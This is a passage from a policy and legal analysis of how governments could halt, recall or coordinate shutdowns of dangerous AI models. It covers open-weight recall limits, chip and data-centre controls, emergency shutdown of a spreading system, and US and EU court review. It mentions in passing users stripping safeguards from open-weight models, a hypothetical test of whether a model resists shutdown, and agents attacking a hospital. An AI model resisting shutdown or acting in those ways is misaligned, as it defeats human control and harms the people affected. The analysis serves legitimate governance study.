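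Developers can contractually require customers to have a backup, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that customers may not prepare one properly. They also advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first. In some settings, such as nuclear launch decisions, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a backup.

For cases like Fable's, Maldonado would have the government tell the company about the flaw confidentially, give it a fixed period to make repairs, and impose restrictions only if the repairs failed. This would suit a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. During an attack, each day of the repair period could bring more victims, so the authority would need to be able to halt the model before negotiating.

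### Why published weights cannot be recalled

None of these measures works for an open-weight model once other people have copies. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

An authority could close the developer's download page and service, and might persuade large websites and cloud companies to remove their copies of the model. But it has no practical way to find every copy on private computers, and people could start sharing the model again from a single remaining copy. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards had hardly hindered its tests of two leading open-weight models.

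Theft has the same effect as publication. If someone steals a hosted model's weights and shares them, the developer can close its service but can't withdraw the stolen copies. A leak can also make other models less safe. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario where a company cuts off even its approved customers, people use another developer's leaked model to bypass the safeguards on the company's stronger hosted model.

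An authority can therefore fully stop an open-weight model only before its weights are published, and Maldonado would place any compulsory evaluation at that stage. That may leave little time. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A regulator that began its review when the hosted version appeared would have had ten days, whereas the US Senate bill of 2024 would have allowed 90.

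A law could require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. Users would find many of its flaws in that time, while the developer could still withdraw it. But a country could enforce such a law only against developers within its legal reach, and an American rule would have had little effect on Moonshot.

### How long does a halt deny a capability?

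Open-weight models also limit what an authority can achieve by halting a hosted model, because one of them will eventually match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long this takes on an index of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

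The time for which a halt denies a capability is roughly this gap at publication minus the time the hosted model has already been available. Suppose the US government had halted Fable 5.1 two weeks after its release and never let it return. A model with an equally high score would have been free to download after:

64 − 14 = 50 days

The government halted Fable 5 on 12 June. If the halt had been permanent, it would have kept the same general level of ability from the public for at most 145 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5.

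These calculations assume that no other company offers an equally capable hosted model in the meantime. This may have been false in June for the ability that worried the government, since Anthropic found that several other models could do the same tasks. The calculations also use a general score to measure danger, although open-weight models seem to be further behind at cyberattacks. AISI put that gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that the gap has not closed further. A prompt halt might therefore delay the spread of a new cyber ability by about half a year.

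Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Barry's comparison, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

### Will users simply switch?

Some critics conclude that halting one model achieves nothing, because its users will move to another. The title of a Risky Business newsletter published during the June halt, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sums up that view. Maldonado argues that a halt can even reduce security, by driving people to models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. She writes that before restricting an American hosted model, the government should have to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same ability. This requirement is close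 to Hoefer's incremental-risk test.

The argument is strongest when the danger is misuse, because an attacker cares only about what a model can do. It is much weaker when the danger comes from how one model behaves. If a developer's agents are attacking a hospital, stopping them ends the attack even if a dozen similar models are for sale.

Delay also has some value against misuse. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. But a halt that applies to everyone also denies defenders the model. The late June arrangement, which gave trusted organisations access to Mythos first, used the delay better than the complete shutdown had.

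Users also can't all switch at once, because serving a large model to many people takes many chips. Krywko reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Once a model's weights are public, other companies can add capacity by hosting it, but most large services run on cloud companies' machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help detect a harmful model, identify who is running it and shut it down, even if it is open-weight. That would work against a large commercial service, but probably not against a criminal running one copy on privately owned chips.

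The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A halt that both governments agreed to enforce could therefore cover more than four-fifths of it. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that the world cannot yet make, verify and enforce such agreements, according to openparliament.ca.

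### What a coordinated halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Bourgon's colleagues Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, sets out the technology needed to halt the advance of AI worldwide, a far more ambitious goal than withdrawing one product. Governments might need to restrict the training of new models, the running of existing ones, and the further training that can make an existing model more capable.

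The paper lists 35 measures and grades how ready each one is. "High" means the measure faces no technical obstacle, "medium" means it needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype. A measure graded high may still not exist anywhere, because no government has chosen to use it. The table groups the grades by type and adds examples of what governments and companies already do.

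| Type of measure | Examples | High / medium / low | Already in place in some form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | 3 / 1 / 1 | US licences for some chip exports |
| Controlling chip production | Inspecting or closing factories, restricting equipment | 2 / 2 / 1 | US controls on some chipmaking equipment |
| Monitoring the use of chips | Limits on training, controls inside data centres or chips | 2 / 3 / 3 | Computing thresholds in EU and US state laws, which trigger duties but do not limit training |
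| Monitoring developers | Reporting, outside testing, whistleblowers | 4 / 2 / 1 | Incident reports in California, voluntary government tests |
| Limiting the spread of models | Securing weights, restricting open release | 2 / 2 / 2 | Access to some hosted models for approved users only |
| Restricting research | Banning some work on AI methods, monitoring researchers | 2 / 2 / 0 | No general ban |

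The three researchers estimated these grades themselves in July 2025 and describe *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* as preliminary, but the pattern is still informative. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre now, but they have no reliable way to learn what those chips are doing without trusting the owner. Controls built into the chips get a low grade, and so does software monitoring, partly because the owner may be able to tamper with it.

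The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed one such control in 2024, a chip that stops working without a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but are not yet secure enough against a determined attempt to get around them. Countries would also have to agree to put the technology in all advanced chips, and it would not affect chips already sold without it.

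One plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* largely avoids the problem by stopping the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced ones, and rival countries could check from satellite images and electricity use that they had closed. This would slow the development of future models, but existing models could keep running on existing chips.

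An emergency would call for faster measures. If a dangerous system is confined to data centres, closing them is a fairly simple way to shut it down. If it has spread to large numbers of personal computers, the paper suggests further research into options such as turning off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. The three researchers don't know whether even these would work. Either could also cut off hospitals and water supplies, so governments would have a strong reason to act before the system spread beyond the data centres.

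## What limits would courts place on a halt?

Courts in the United States and the European Union would probably let a government briefly halt one dangerous model if a statute clearly authorised the order and the developer soon got a hearing. An approval requirement for every frontier model is easier to challenge, at least in the United States, because a court might treat it as requiring a licence to speak. The lawsuit over Fable ended before a judge ruled, so these predictions rest mostly on older cases.

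Two hypothetical cases help compare the objections. In the first, Congress bans the release of any frontier model until a federal agency approves it. In the second, agents running on a hosted model break into a hospital's computers, and the agency orders the developer to take that model offline for 30 days.

In 2025, Mark and Scher studied the litigation risks of approval rules in the United States. The supervising institute's page for a retitled version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the project as a starting point outside the institute team's expertise (Mark, 2025).

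### Is releasing a model speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and federal courts in California found that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that code can be speech, but that judges should also consider what the code does when it runs.

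Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, which conveys no ideas to a reader.

A developer challenging a halt would have a stronger argument if it relied on the model's answers. The First Amendment protects audiences as well as speakers, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, without giving the model any rights.

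Recent rulings have left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's exchanges with a teenager who killed himself, the judge let the company assert its users' speech rights but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that she tied this finding to the early stage of the case, which settled in January 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a California judge ruled that personalised social media feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech.

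xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI that makes fake nude images of real people could have produced a clearer answer. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law but did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). A federal appeals court has sided with xAI and paused the law, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, but a temporary pause doesn't settle the constitutional question.

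Commentators disagree about what limits courts should place on a halt. Corbin Barthold argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may say. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that without such protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. But Joel Thayer, in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened AI companies' case, especially against child safety rules. EFF's example is a good reason for judges to examine why the government halted a model, though it only weakly supports treating every halt as censorship.

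### Which halts would the First Amendment allow?

A rule that restricts particular topics or views must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires only that the rule be substantially related to an important government interest.

The halt order after the hospital attack would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and held that the closure did not raise a First Amendment problem. Breaking into a hospital, like prostitution, is conduct rather than speech. Even if a judge applied the First Amendment, the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 would help the government. The Court upheld a law that would shut down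 the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress could legitimately worry about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data. The developer would have a much better case if the agency had acted because it disliked the model's answers about politics.

The approval requirement is harder to classify. A test of whether a model resists shutdown concerns its behaviour, but a test of whether it explains how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny. They are somewhat reassured by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think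 biological weapons fit this precedent well, though some judges may find loss of control too speculative.

A licensing scheme for speech must also have procedural safeguards, namely clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Approval requirements usually put the burden of proof on the applicant, and the last safeguard would reverse that. If a court applied it to AI, the agency could require the developer to run tests and hand over the results, but could not refuse a model merely because the evidence was inconclusive. Courts do not demand all these safeguards for content-neutral licences, so lawmakers have a strong reason to base refusals on what a model does.

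According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), rules that make developers publish information raise a separate speech problem, which California is already testing. A duty to give the agency test results confidentially should be easier to defend than a duty to publish them.

The government would find it hardest to stop the publication of research. When it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it failed to show the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage that such an order requires. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. If the National Security Agency turned its reported request for a pause in cryptography research into a ban on publishing the results, it would probably have to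 meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

### Must the developer get a hearing first?

The Constitution requires due process before the government takes away someone's property. Courts weigh how much the company stands to lose, how likely a better procedure is to prevent a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government.

A developer applying for its first approval has a fairly weak claim, because it has no existing right to lose. Mark and Scher cite a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court held that a university did not owe a professor a hearing when it chose not to renew his one-year contract, because he had no entitlement to another year. A developer has a stronger claim once the agency has granted an approval. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be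 liable. Approvals that expire after a fixed time would limit what a developer could claim.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could seize rotten poultry without first giving the owner a hearing, because he could sue later. The hospital order should therefore be upheld if a hearing follows within days. A court could object to the FRONTIER Act, because a 30-day order might end before the developer got a decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would get one sooner.

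A company keeps its right to know the case against it even when the government cites national security. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. The June order's main due process weakness is therefore that the letter gave no reasons, although later talks gave Anthropic some chance to reply.

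### Must the government pay compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher don't address whether a halt would require compensation, but older cases suggest that developers would usually lose such claims. For most regulations, courts consider the economic loss, how much the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind an investment, and the character of the government's action.

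A developer that loses 30 days of sales and keeps its model has a weaker claim to compensation than the owners in two earlier Supreme Court cases. In 1942 the government closed gold mines that it considered inessential to the war, and in 1958 the Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation.

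If the government refuses approval after a company has spent a billion dollars on training, the company could lose far more. Its takings claim would be strongest if Congress had passed the law after the training began. But the company could repair the model and apply again, and investors in a dangerous technology can reasonably expect regulation. The government would run a greater risk if it seized the weights for its own use, because courts usually treat physical appropriation as a taking, whatever its economic effect. A company that wins a takings claim normally receives money but does not get the halt reversed.

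### Has Congress clearly authorised the halt?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the agency could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift away from coal. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

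An agency would almost certainly lose in court if it used existing law to require approval for all frontier models. Mark and Scher find no agency with that authority. The hospital order affects one model for a month, so a judge might not consider it a major question. The agency would still need a statute that covers the order, and an old law can easily fail to do so. For example, there is doubt about whether using a chatbot counts as an export.

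Clear legislation would largely remove this objection. The agency would then have to write detailed rules and give a reasonable explanation for each refusal. By Mark and Scher's figures, two White House reviews and a public comment period can take 240 days, not counting drafting. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. Congress could exempt the agency from parts of this process, though rushed rules are more likely to contain mistakes that developers can challenge.

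### Recalling a model in the European Union

European courts would be less concerned with whether a model's output counts as speech. Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the EU's highest court lets legislators restrict it in many ways in the public interest. A restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate.

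Proportionality has three parts. The measure must be capable of achieving its aim, there must be no milder measure that works equally well, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. Suppose the Commission recalls a general-purpose model because users can get it to write cyberattacks. For a hosted model, the recall would clearly pass the first part, because closing access stops attacks made with it. For an open-weight model, the Commission could justify removing the download page, but would struggle to defend an order to retrieve copies the developer cannot reach.

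The second part would probably decide the case. The developer would argue that a new filter, slower access or a list of approved users could have solved the problem. The Commission should therefore record which of these alternatives it considered and why none would have worked quickly enough. The judges would also consider the hospitals and businesses that depended on the model for lawful work, so an order that gave them time to switch to something else would be easier to defend.

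In 1998 the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin as a growth promoter in animal feed because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the EU could act before the danger was fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A demonstration that a model can write working attacks would meet that standard more easily than a theory about what its successor might do.

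The developer also has a right to be heard, to see its file and to receive reasons for the decision. An EU court can annul a decision if a proper hearing might have changed it, so if the Commission acts urgently, it would be wise to hear the developer soon afterwards.

The recall would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the company obtained interim relief. The company would have to show that it had an arguable case and faced serious, irreparable harm before the judgment, and the judge would then weigh the public interest. Lost revenue seldom counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, and Pfizer failed to get its ban suspended. A large developer would probably fail too, but a start-up with one product would have a better chance.

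American judges ask similar questions before they suspend a law or order. In the Minnesota case, the judge noted that xAI had sued almost three months after the ban became law and days before it took effect. He wrote that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

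### Who might abuse the power?

An official could use a halt to punish a critic or help a competitor. Rozenshtein raised this concern about the June order, which he called a "standardless export letter". The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not prove that the security concern was false, but without a published standard, outsiders could not easily check it.

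Courts offer some protection against this. A company can challenge unequal treatment, but it must show that the government had no rational basis for it, which is very hard. A retaliation claim under the First Amendment is more promising. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the Pentagon had violated the Constitution by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also reported, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that an appeals court in Washington had upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Judges may therefore disagree even about closely related decisions against the same company.

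Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a government power to block dangerous models or reverse their release. He compared this power to the regulation of aircraft and limited it to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would assess each model, and the law would guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

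The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay offers several such protections, which lawmakers could combine:

- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own view of the risk.
- It would have to ask a court for most remedies. In an emergency it could impose one provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
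- It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers would get expedited review.

These rules would make a vindictive halt difficult, but they would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger the evaluator had missed. If the rules had applied in June, Amazon's findings would not have been enough to halt Fable unless an evaluator had first accepted that they showed a significant catastrophic risk. It would be safer to let the agency use its own evidence in an emergency and have a judge examine that evidence within days.

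Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. The proposal would exempt developers with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending, so it would not burden most start-ups. But a fast-growing rival would lose the exemption at about the time it became a serious competitor.

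### Notice, speed and secrecy

To protect the company that receives the order, Maldonado calls for written notice, time to repair the flaw, proof that the same ability is not already available elsewhere, narrower measures before a shutdown, and a right of appeal. She also wants a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to everyone.

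She gives a practical reason as well as a legal one. If companies lose their product after disclosing a weakness, they will disclose less. The government would then learn about dangers later, which would make its power to halt models less useful.

A repair period would be too slow during an attack, and public notice of a jailbreak could teach criminals how to use it. Maldonado partly addresses these problems by keeping reports confidential and making an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But an official may not know in the first hour whether an attack will become catastrophic, and would have no time to survey the world's other models.

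The agency can provide most of these protections after it issues the order. It could halt the model at once, give the company written reasons the same day and, if the danger is misuse, compare the model with competing models before renewing the order.

Secrecy from the public is also easier to justify than secrecy from the company or the court. Just Security notes that the government does not publish "is informed" letters. A judge can read classified evidence in private, and the agency can publish a short account once the company has fixed the flaw. If the agency published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was treating companies alike. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order turned a secretive voluntary process into "de facto licensing". A formal power with published rules would at least give developers a decision to challenge.

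### Designing a halt power that survives review

The following features would help in both legal systems, except where the table names an American rule.

| Feature | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| A statute that expressly lets a named agency refuse or halt AI models | The agency lacks authority (major questions doctrine in the US; legal basis in the EU). |
| Triggers based on dangerous abilities or conduct, never on a model's opinions | The halt is censorship. |
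| For approvals, a fixed deadline and a duty on the agency to justify a refusal in court | The licence is an unlawful prior restraint (US). |
| Written reasons and the unclassified evidence, on the day of the order if possible | The company cannot answer the case against it. |
| A hearing within days of an emergency order, and quick access to a judge | The government acted without due process or ignored the right to be heard. |
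| A record of the milder measures considered, and time for safety-critical customers to move when the danger allows | The halt is disproportionate. |
| An expiry date, renewal only on new findings, and stated conditions for return | A temporary order has become a permanent ban. |
| The developer keeps the weights in secure storage | The government has taken property and owes compensation. |
| The same test for every model of similar ability, with published decisions | The agency is favouring a competitor or punishing a critic. |
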